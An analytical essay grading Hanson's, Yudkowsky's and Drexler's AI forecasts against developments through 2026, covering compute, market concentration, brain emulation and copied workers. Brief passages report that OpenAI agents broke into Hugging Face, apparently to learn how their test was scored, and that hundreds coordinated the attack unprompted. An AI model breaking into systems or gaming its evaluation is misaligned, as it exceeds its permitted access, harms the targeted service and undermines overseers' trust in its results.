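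The disagreement is partly about what comes in lumps. In the terms Hanson used in 2019, a base model is clearly a lump in tasks, because one system does work that Drexler expected many systems to do. But developers can build such a model from thousands of small innovations, and several companies can each build one. Barnett's argument is therefore a strong objection to Drexler's forecast of specialization but a much weaker one to Hanson's forecast about leads.

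Barnett also accepted that generality had increased gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Barnett guessed that a model able to automate almost everything would need 100,000 to 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely able to automate a few valuable tasks. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase takes a little over eight years and a 10-billion-fold increase almost seventeen. Automating almost everything in that time would be very fast for an economy, but rivals would have plenty of time to train their own base models.

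### Computing power and content

Hanson was also right to emphasize computing power. Doubling every six months for eight years multiplies it by about 65,000. Much of the progress in those years came from running old methods on a larger scale, which he had said was usual in AI. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the boom in 2012, mattered mainly because its makers trained it on graphics chips, which let them make it far larger. GPT-3 was largely a much bigger version of GPT-2.

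Yudkowsky had expected design to matter much more. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and storing them takes hundreds of times the memory of an ordinary 2008 desktop. Yudkowsky was describing what an excellent design could do, so large models don't prove him wrong. But the leading companies got there with enormous amounts of hardware.

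Computing power doesn't explain everything, though. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training some of the models it scores, and it labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Operations in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 trillion trillion | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 trillion trillion | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 trillion trillion | 150.0 |
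| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 trillion trillion | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 trillion trillion | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training computation. Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored it with about an eightieth of the training computation. Better methods and data must account for a lot of this. Reasoning at length may too, since it uses more computing power when a model answers rather than when it trains. Followers can also save a great deal by learning from models that others have paid to develop.

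Developers made most of these gains within the same broad design, so the gains don't support Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture. Training models to reason is the best candidate for a single large new idea, and it added to transformers rather than replacing them. Hanson was right that content and computing power would matter more than new architecture.

He was less successful at predicting where the content would come from. He had expected serious projects to import Cyc's facts if broad knowledge proved important. Broad knowledge did prove important, but developers got it from text that people had written for other purposes.

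Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark about raw data is too vague to score. It looks badly wrong if web pages count as raw data, but prescient if they count as the human heritage he said AI would have to inherit.

### A few companies at the front

Progress can spread widely and still leave a small number of companies in charge. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. More companies release open-weight models, though users concentrate on a few of them. At least eleven companies have recently trained models at or fairly near the frontier: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Amazon. Far more companies sell AI services.

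Barnett had predicted this concentration in 2023, reasoning that only a few firms could pay the fixed cost of training the best base models, and that a firm a hundred times behind in computing power would have practically no customers. The record supports his claim about training costs better than his claim about customers. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with perhaps a tenth of GPT-5's computation, and demand for its successor exceeded the company's capacity. Followers also limit what the leaders can charge. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5.

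In Hanson's summary of Drexler's 2019 report, specific services are "often supplied by separate firms". Many separate firms do sell AI services today, but a large share of those services depend on base models from a few suppliers. That concentration seems to count against Drexler's forecast, at least as Hanson described it.

Hanson's phrase may overstate what Drexler claimed. In a discussion of Barnett's essay, one commenter remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole system of services on a single floor of DeepMind's building. Later recollections of these debates are unreliable, but this one agrees with section 34 of the report, where Drexler wrote that automated research was compatible with strong or weak centralization. Drexler's model therefore did not include a prediction about market structure, so the small number of leading companies is not evidence for or against it.

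Hanson had not ruled out large firms either. In the same post, he suggested that anyone who feared them should reduce the things that make technology companies big, such as patent pools and the fixed costs of complying with regulation. He didn't mention the fixed cost of training a model, which was Barnett's reason for predicting concentration.

### What happens if research speeds up

In 2008, Hanson listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest (Hanson and Yudkowsky, pages 12 to 14). Competitors stay closer when information leaks, when they share standards, and when they own parts of one another. For example, Google and Amazon train their own models but have also invested in Anthropic. The gap widens when resources are unequal or when winning once makes it easier to win again, which Hanson called cumulative advantage.

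Automated research could greatly increase cumulative advantage. Suppose a company is three months ahead, and automation then doubles the speed of its research but not its rivals'. Over the next year, it makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace while they make 12, so its lead grows from three months to fifteen. If everyone's research doubles in speed, followers still arrive three months late, but the leader makes what used to be six months of progress in that time.

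METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and such a speedup could widen the leaders' advantage. Having many users could also help them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed developers to gain a clear technical advantage by training models directly on feedback from customers, which companies that release their weights may never see. So far, the lags behind the leaders have not grown much. Moonshot's fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although progress was speeding up, so a 64-day lag may have represented more progress than it once did.

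Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull away only after it became good at improving itself, and no AI can yet develop its successor without people. Both men would have expected AI companies to be roughly equal before that point, so their rough equality is little evidence for Hanson over Yudkowsky. Sharing between companies is better evidence for Hanson, because Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking it would be hard already applied to the AI of the time.

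The distributed-growth claim was right that innovations would spread between projects. It is still unclear whether most of the gains came from small innovations, because the citation test is inconclusive and the transformer is a serious counterexample. It is also unclear whether one project will run far ahead. None had by December 2026, but Hanson did not say when the race would be over, and the period about which he and Yudkowsky most disagreed may only be starting.

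## Brain emulation: the forecast and the state of the science

Hanson's emulation claim is that brain emulations, or "ems", will probably arrive before human-level AI built by other means, and will then make up the economy's workforce. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would.

### Why emulations might come first

Emulation appealed mainly because engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson how anyone could emulate an organ that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that engineers need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, not why the whole arrangement works.

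A brain emulation, or em, would require three technologies: scanners that record a brain's cells and connections, models of how each type of cell behaves, and computers powerful enough to run the resulting emulation. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected ems to become cheap "within perhaps a century".

Hanson's argument also depended on ordinary AI progressing slowly. The researchers he had questioned estimated that AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, the same range he gives in his blog post *Researcher returns diminish*. He concluded that other AI would be "less than halfway" to human level when ems arrived.

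*Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, objected that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, yet had not asked neuroscientists about his own date for brain emulations. It also argued that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology, citing cars, which don't imitate muscle, and the Wright brothers' plane, which didn't flap its wings.

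Hanson's confidence varied. In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), he saw a "decent chance" that robots as smart as humans would begin a new economic era, and wrote that those robots "might" be ems. In his summary of the 2016 book, he called ems the likely source of that era. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10 percent overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures suggest about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold.

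Most of the book is therefore a conditional forecast. Hanson told Klein in *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that it works out what happens if ems are the first cheap human-level AI. Whether ems arrive first and what their economy would look like need separate scores.

### The economy Hanson expected

An employer who needed a million workers could train one brain emulation and copy it a million times. Hanson estimated that once a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs, and engineers had found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware.

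Hanson called all the copies of one person a "clan" and expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports a stronger claim, that only a few hundred to a thousand people would ever be scanned. Hanson's chapter summaries don't include that limit, only the forecast of who would earn most of the money.

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Factories can make machines quickly but can't make skilled workers; in an em economy, they could make both. Hanson noted that machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equal in value to the ones they contain. He also noted that farming and industry each brought growth over a hundred times faster than in the era before, and a hundredth of fifteen years is just under two months. From these two arguments he estimated that an em economy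 would double every few weeks. Reason gives his baseline as a month, and at that rate the economy would be about 17 million times larger in two years. Hanson expected the em era to last only a year or two.

### Scanning

In 2024, researchers published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. The connectome of a male's central nervous system followed in September 2026, announced in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

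Mammal brains are much harder to map. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent review, reports that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. That is about 0.2 percent of the brain, and software did most of the tracing. In a similar piece of human cortex, people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

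Proofreading used to be the main expense in mapping a brain. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million to image and another $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks the whole job could be done in five years for $100 million. Researchers can expand the tissue to twenty times its size, which makes the connections visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also give each neuron its own color, and AI can do much of the proofreading.

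Cost estimates for mapping a human brain are still far apart. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* budgets $100 billion for a human connectome and projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for 86 billion neurons. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which relies partly on calculations by Claude, estimates that scanning alone would cost about $4 billion and take 16,000 microscopes a year. Those microscopes would combine two techniques that nobody has yet combined at that scale.

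### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

A wiring diagram of the neurons, or connectome, has not been enough to emulate even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Scientists have had its connectome for almost forty years, but the best models reproduce its basic movements and can't learn. To set a model's parameters, researchers also need to know what each neuron does in a living animal. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is held still. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

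Fly models have produced more impressive results. In 2024, a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model of the whole fly brain, and the activity that followed roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of all 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model can't form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

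After the male fly connectome came out, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, "We have not uploaded flies." The fly playing Beat Saber had been trained on a single piece of music and made little use of visual input.

Researchers presented a more careful model at a neuroscience conference that November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes how they linked the fly's nerve cord to 96 simulated leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons that adjust its gait became active in a pattern like that of a living fly. Activating those neurons directly also made it turn.

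None of these models is an emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues use the term. An emulation has to produce the right output through the same internal causes as the original, while a simulation only has to get the output right. According to Schons, an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

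An emulation's inability to learn would matter a great deal to an employer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

### Computing power

Computing power is the closest of the three technologies to being ready. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed. The team had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one author's brain, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. Schons estimates that even a simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 chips, which would spend most of their time moving data. A large data center could supply the chips, but nobody has the biological data the model would need.

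### Which will come first?

Emulation research has roughly kept to Hanson's schedule. In 2008 he guessed that emulation would take two to six decades, which would put it between 2028 and 2068. Schons expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. MxSchons' *Press & Media* says that faithful emulations of insects and small fish may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. This is good progress for a field with fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation.

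Hanson was wrong about how soon ordinary AI would arrive. In 2019, the year GPT-2 was released, he still expected it to take at least another century. By November 2026, the best AI agent could handle 41 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In brain emulation research, the best virtual fly could walk and turn.

Brain emulation and AI both needed enormous amounts of data, and AI developers found theirs in text on the web, which turned out to be a much cheaper source of human knowledge than brain scans. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. That difference is crucial for preserving a person, but it matters little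 for tasks such as drafting a contract.

Hanson has since put less weight on ems than in the 2016 summary, though no less than in 2015, when the wording was "might". In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expected AI to dominate the economy sometime in the next few centuries, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms".

Hanson's forecast that ems would arrive before fully human-level AI is still open, because neither exists yet, but it will probably fail. For him to be right, AI would have to stall for decades or be stopped by governments for that long. His supporting forecast, that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived, looks even less likely to come true. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a very capable AI could develop human emulations in about a year, or six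 months at best, so ems might come after human-level AI and be developed by it.

### Copies of a person and copies of a model

Hanson's economics may still apply to a workforce that isn't made of ems. In a 2016 critique for Econlib, Bryan Caplan noticed that many of the arguments in *The Age of Em* infer that ems will do X in situation Y because humans do, and ems are copies of humans. Those arguments don't apply to a general model, which isn't a copy of a human. The arguments that require only that workers can be copied cheaply have held up much better.

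| Hanson's deduction | What it depends on | Does it apply to general models? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived copies do most of the work | Starting and ending a copy costs little | Yes |
| Most work goes to copies of a few originals | Employers can copy the best worker without limit | Yes, with far fewer than 1,000 originals |
| Training costs little per worker | One copy trains and the others inherit its skills | Yes |
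| Pay falls close to the cost of hardware | Many originals compete | In part, for prices |
| The economy doubles every few weeks | Factories can make workers for nearly every job | Not so far |
| Workers take breaks, fall in love and retire | Workers have human minds | No |
| Clans handle their members' finances, legal liability and politics | Copies own things and trust one another | No |

The emulation most like an AI agent is what Hanson called a "spur", a copy that begins work in the morning and ends or retires by the close of the day. He expected spurs to do most of the work done by emulations, often in tasks of about an hour, and to cost a half or a third as much as other workers. The drawback was that nobody would learn from the work. An AI agent likewise does a job and stops, with its parameters unchanged. The thousand agents that Anthropic set to work on Fermat's Last Theorem were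 like spurs copied from the same original.

Hanson argues that ems would see the end of a spur, a copy made for a short task, as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying. He needed that argument because an emulated human mind might object to being ended. *Book Review* describes an employer who gives an em surgeon one good night's sleep, saves a copy and starts each shift from it. A company that rents a general AI model doesn't need to do this, because the model doesn't get tired.

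Hanson's deduction about wages applies less well to AI models. Ems work for pay because they want to go on existing and have to rent the hardware they run on. AI models aren't paid, so the deduction applies to the price of their work instead, and the income goes to the companies that own the models and the chips. Hanson also assumed about a thousand competing originals, many more than the number of leading models, so competition may not push prices as close to the cost of hardware.

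Hanson assumed that nobody would understand brains well enough to make more than a limited set of adjustments to an em. AI developers don't fully understand their models either, but they can train better ones. Hanson expected an em to grow inflexible and retire within a few subjective centuries, or a few calendar months at the typical em speed of a thousand times human speed. Leading AI models are replaced about as quickly, but only because developers release better ones.

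He also expected ems in strange situations to suspect a simulated test and therefore be especially loyal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored, did not show this loyalty. Unlike these agents, a person who suspects a test may behave well to protect a career.

The growth forecast is still unresolved. Copying a model is already far cheaper than copying a person would be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one em would cost about $40,000 an hour, and that the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model. Hanson's monthly doubling, however, requires copies that can replace people in nearly every job, including building the factories. An em could do so by definition, since it has all the abilities of the person it was copied from. Today's models can't replace people that broadly, and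 the work still left to people limits how fast the economy can grow.

Hanson's predictions about the economics of copies were partly right. His rivals could have made the same deductions, since any software is easy to copy, but he was the one who worked them out in detail. A reader of *The Age of Em* in 2016 would have been less surprised to see a thousand identical agents sharing a job than someone who expected Drexler's pool of specialists.

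## How the forecasters and their critics have judged the record

Several people, including Drexler himself, have graded these forecasts. They looked at much the same events but reached very different verdicts, mainly because they were grading different claims.

### Drexler grades his own report

In 2023, Drexler summarized the argument of each section of his 2019 report and commented on what language models had changed. He concluded that his abstract model of AI development "fits today's reality quite well", even though the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

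His concessions are the most useful part, since he knows what he had in mind in 2019 and had no reason to invent mistakes. He wrote that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", whereas a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. This helps to clarify the report's ambiguous statement that such services "will or readily could" run on distinct systems, since he evidently expected that they would.

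He also conceded some points about agents. In 2019 he had argued that people who imagine one general agent leave a lot of complicated machinery unexplained. He now accepted that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened this argument, because they combine broad abilities in one system. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought before, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unitary agents were more valuable or safer than systems of task-focused ones.

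One reader argued that someone who simply wants more money would value an agent that earns it by any means, with hardly any supervision, and that a pool of services doesn't provide that. In a discussion of Barnett's essay, another commenter suggested how Drexler might answer. A million people would give their agents the same instruction, the agents would all try the same strategies, and the owners would do no better than with an index fund unless they had some private advantage. This is plausible for honest business. The commenter was less sure about fraud, where agents could do very well if criminals improved faster than the banks' defenses.

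Drexler's overall verdict is weaker evidence than his concessions, because he chose what to grade. He skipped sections 26 to 37 as too broad or outside his focus, though this didn't obviously help him, since section 37 contains one of his best forecasts, that neural networks would use ordinary software. His summaries are a bigger problem. In section 38 of the report, he predicted "diminishing returns" from making one system general, and this prediction failed more clearly than any other. His 2023 summary of that section covers coordination and delegation but omits the prediction, so he never graded it, and he judged that practical applications "align with the argument". The omission may have been an accident, because ChatGPT-4 wrote the first drafts of the summaries.

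A self-assessment like this is good evidence of what the author meant and which mistakes he admits, but poor evidence that the forecast succeeded, unless someone else chooses which claims to check.

### What Drexler expected after 2023

Drexler ended his review with new expectations but gave no dates or probabilities for them. He was writing after the release of GPT-4, when some of what he expected had already begun.

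| Expectation in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Services based on language models will keep expanding, alongside others such as protein design and image generation | Both kinds have expanded | Held |
| The best general systems will very likely use several models, even for language tasks | Some do, but the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem all ran the same one | Held in part |
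| The most versatile services will interpret what people want and coordinate other models | Claude runs specialized protein-design models for its users | Held |
| These services will come to work like aligned, general agents, and their failures will be softer | They work like general agents, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face | Held in part |
| The main threat will be the actions of "misaligned humans" | People can read the same incident either way | Too vague to score |

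The last expectation is too vague to judge because Drexler counted irresponsibility, along with malice and the pursuit of power, as a way for humans to be misaligned. Readers can therefore count the Hugging Face attack for him if they blame OpenAI's carelessness, or against him if they blame the agents.

### A new case for specialists

In June 2025, Drexler made a new argument for specialized models in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model one tenth as large therefore needs one hundredth of the computation. With the computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters,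 a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, 100 times as many as the large one.

But by the same arithmetic, each small model needs one hundredth as much text as the large one, so 10,000 of them need 100 times as much. If they share text, they will learn many of the same things and waste much of the extra capacity. If they don't, somebody has to find 100 times as much good text. Adding up parameters also doesn't show that any of the small models can do a task that needs a large one, such as translating a text that requires expert knowledge.

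Drexler admitted that specialization had produced only "limited results to date". He explained that the necessary expertise is in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not in AI companies, which had found it easier to spend money on training general models. He expected AI assistance to remove this obstacle by letting cardiologists, for example, build their own cardiology models. There is little sign of this in medicine so far, as the best general models remain far ahead of the medical ones. Specialized models have done better in translation and programming contests, but technology companies, not outside experts, made those models.

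His evidence that the industry was already reorganizing around specialists was thin. For the details, he reproduced Claude's summary of a report that an OpenAI research tool had compiled from more than 100 sources. He had not checked it, and told readers not to cite the specifics as facts. A better example was Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It fits Drexler's picture of coordinated parts, but it relies on a general model to coordinate them.

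By 2025 Drexler had begun describing general models as specialists in coordination. If a very broad model counts as a specialist in breadth, no amount of generality can be evidence against specialization. But he also made a claim that could turn out to be false, that the general part would end up "coordinating rather than containing all capabilities". So far, the leading models contain a great many of the capabilities themselves. In a footnote he wrote that in 2019 he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models, but that "the broader picture remains intact".

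### Prediction or exploration?

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published in AI Prospects by January 2026, Drexler wrote that systems with many components "have become dominant" and that his framework had "anticipated this direction". Near the end, he wrote that the work "is not an exercise in prediction". But he deserves credit for anticipating events only to the extent that they could have proved him wrong.

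Owen Cotton-Barratt, an admirer who has read Drexler for more than a decade and discussed these ideas with him, takes the second statement seriously. In Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt describes Drexler's recent writing as neither a straight prediction nor quite a prescription, and says Drexler wants readers to see what people could build so that they can choose better. That is a fair defense of the newsletter, but not of the 2019 report, in which Drexler gave reasons why developers would behave as he expected.

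Cotton-Barratt also lists questions that Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents even if powerful alternatives existed, and what to make of the trend toward very large models that only a few companies can afford. Much of what the 2019 forecasts got wrong concerned the demand for agents and the rise of these large models.

In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a critic pointed to a comparison of thirty-year forecasts made by seven futurists in 1995, in which Drexler came last. He had expected complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a large part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. A defender answered that in 1986 Drexler had predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, which hardly anyone else imagined. Another reply was that if all these things happened by 2056,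 Drexler would be wrong by a factor of two, which would still be mostly a success. The critic was confident that no more than one of them would happen by then.

The 1995 forecasts are a good reason to distrust Drexler's dates, but they have less bearing on the 2019 report, which mostly avoids dates and describes how AI would be organized. A more relevant complaint came from a reader of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* on LessWrong, who said most of a recent Drexler essay was "vague big metaphors" that explained no mechanism. A forecast without a mechanism is hard to score because it's unclear what it rules out.

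### One AI or millions?

Barnett was more favorable in a 2023 essay, agreeing with much of Drexler's report, perhaps even its core, but thought it had missed base models. The report gave Barnett the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, beginning with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. Barnett allowed that Drexler might not have intended this, and excused the omission because the report came out just before GPT-2. Barnett also thought Drexler was right that there would be "millions of AIs" rather than one huge system acting as a unified entity.

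Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called that claim false. He argued that all the copies of ChatGPT had the same parameters, the same memories and nearly the same values, and formed no rival factions. Drexler had described a modular world of many services, but the field had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". Kokotajlo gave Drexler no credit for expecting AIs to be copied, since Yudkowsky had expected that too. He thought Yudkowsky's 2017 picture of a single system that becomes an agent during training was holding up better than Drexler's.

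Barnett replied that GPT-4 was "just a bounded service" that did not plot with its copies and whose values could change with the prompt. Barnett added that a human assistant can also be highly general, yet people divide their work among many specialized jobs. Kokotajlo suggested that they make some forecasts and reassess them in two years. They did not settle the terms, but more than three years have passed, enough time to check the main points.

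Kokotajlo was right about the direction of the products, as companies have turned language models from services that answer questions into agents that act. Kokotajlo also saw no sign of millions of different versions of the largest models, each adapted by further training and owned by a different company, and this still hasn't happened. Most companies give the same few models different instructions and tools. Eleven or more developers now train models near the frontier, so "three big labs" is out of date, but there are still very few developers compared with the number of uses.

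The evidence on whether copies act as one is more mixed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face joined forces without anyone telling them to, as Kokotajlo's view would suggest, but about 500 of the agents on the message board did not take part. Anthropic has also found that agents work together poorly when they are long-lived equals with their own goals. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages, as the first agent ecology to combine large scale with "the messiness of the real world". Agents there can behave differently even if they start from the same model, because their owners give them different instructions and they have different conversations.

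MindBlog's *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) summarizes an argument by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas that intelligence is plural and social. They imagine an agent that splits into copies when it meets a hard problem, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. The Fermat team worked much like this. Kokotajlo could accept this whole description of intelligence and still call the team one agent, because every member had the same parameters and goal.

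The right way to count AI systems depends on the purpose. Barnett warned that a fault in a base model could carry over to every product built on it, and the relevant number for that risk is the handful of trained models. For predicting whether AIs will check one another's work, compete or conspire, the running copies and what each one is trying to do are what matter. Drexler's 2019 forecast was about distinct systems with distinct abilities, so Kokotajlo's way of counting is better for scoring it, and by that count Drexler was wrong.

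### Scoring Hanson against Yudkowsky

The most careful outside assessment of Hanson is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn. To avoid picking only the best or worst predictions, 1a3orn chose one document, the 700-page collection of the debate, and mostly used claims the debaters had made more than once. 1a3orn skimmed parts that seemed irrelevant and asked readers to report any missing predictions.

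| Question | Who did better, according to 1a3orn | How clear the result was |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Clear |
| Would AI come before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky | Clear, but worth little because both men were very unsure of the dates |
| Could AIs easily exchange what they had learned? | Hanson | Clear |
| Would improvements in one project help others? | Hanson | Clear |
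| Would computing power matter as much as algorithms? | Hanson | Clear |
| Would AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Perhaps Hanson | Unclear |
| Would simple designs generalize widely? | Neither | Unclear, as Yudkowsky probably never predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better". Two of Hanson's three clear wins overlap, because the shared designs that let AIs exchange knowledge also let improvements spread. If they count as one, the score is tied at two each and the result depends on how much weight each question gets. 1a3orn thought computing power was a little more important than Cyc. That seems right, since computing power has shaped the whole industry and Cyc was a single project. Hanson had also begun to back away from Cyc by 2011, when he admitted that it might hold too little information or store it in the wrong format.

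1a3orn also drew the broader lesson that forecasters should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. Hanson had used standard economics, while Yudkowsky had reasoned from the evolution of the human brain. The advice is sensible, but a handful of overlapping results from one debate gives it little support.

Events since 2023 have strengthened some of these judgments. 1a3orn wrote that people were exchanging what AIs had learned, but that AIs were not yet doing so themselves. Agents now send one another messages and share databases, which supports Hanson's position. Rapid progress in ordinary AI has strengthened Yudkowsky's position on emulations.

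It is still hard to say who was right about how much AI needs human knowledge. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero showed that AI could do without it. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because his view had always been compatible with narrow tools improving quickly without much human knowledge. Language models then turned out to need enormous amounts of human writing. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, listed 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture. OpenAI's o3 later learned some of its programming methods by trial and error, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but only after learning from text that people had written.

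Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who criticized Yudkowsky's forecasting record in 2022, thought that Hanson had been too positive about Cyc and had overrated the importance of having many different modules. But he found Hanson closer to the truth than Yudkowsky on computing power and data. Garfinkel said openly that he had picked examples to counter what seemed like excessive deference to Yudkowsky, so they were not a fair sample of the record. His criticism of Hanson is more credible because it did not serve that purpose.

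One commenter was amazed that anyone could look at a decade of deep learning and think it vindicated Hanson. Another argued that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that many others have avoided mistakes only by never making a bold claim. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. That distinction applies to all the forecasters here. For example, Hanson's economics of copied workers was original and useful, but it is no reason to trust his century-long timeline.

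### The prediction nobody could find

Yudkowsky has claimed that his view held up better than Hanson's. In a conversation with Ngo, he said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" and had expected developers to train systems on many separate domains, with little of what was learned in one helping in another. Yudkowsky remembered arguing the opposite in their debate. He said that people can design cars although the human brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so a general mechanism must be able to learn many subjects.

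1a3orn searched the collection for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find this argument. In the nearest passage, Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could match people at biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs. He was predicting that capable systems would be broad, not that a simple design would be enough to make them so. He also predicted that only a few big insights separated AI from human ability, but a system based on a few insights can still be complicated, as rockets are.

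Hanson's words only partly support Yudkowsky's account. His "pure fantasy" remark about raw data fits it, since GPT-3 was a large step along the path he had dismissed. But Hanson also expected future superintelligences to have "vast and broad mental capacities", based mainly on content and computing power, and GPT-3 had a lot of both. None of the passages that 1a3orn quotes from Hanson rules out one system with many abilities. Yudkowsky seems to have turned a real difference in emphasis into a more specific prediction than Hanson made.

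Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 was also simpler and more general than he had argued a system could be. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, he said that Dario Amodei, who had helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had "made something like an advance prediction about it". On this account, neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw GPT-3.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual progress, responded to Yudkowsky's claims about his record by offering to bet on almost any near-term question. A bet would have required them to agree on wording and a date, which would have saved later graders much searching.

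Hanson and Yudkowsky have not moved closer to agreement since their debate. In 2023, 1a3orn put Hanson's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at under 1 percent and Yudkowsky's at over 99 percent. Karnofsky, by contrast, went from being fairly dismissive of AI risk to taking it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel treated this as a reason to trust Karnofsky's later judgment. Karnofsky's change of mind is weak evidence about the tool claim, since a person can worry about AI whether it comes as tools or as agents.

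### Why the judges disagree

Much of the disagreement about Drexler's forecast is over what counts as a "service". A 2019 review of his report on the blog Slate Star Codex described a superintelligent Google Translate that would know hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns but would still be just a translation app. A reader who pictures services this way would count a chatbot that translates, writes code and gives medical advice as a failure of the forecast. In his 2023 review, Drexler listed translation, writing code and answering medical questions as distinct services that one technology provides, and on that reading the same chatbot would count as several successes.

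Drexler's definition allows both readings, but he deserves little credit under the broad one, because nearly everyone in 2019 expected AI to perform many tasks for many customers. His riskier prediction was that different systems would perform them.

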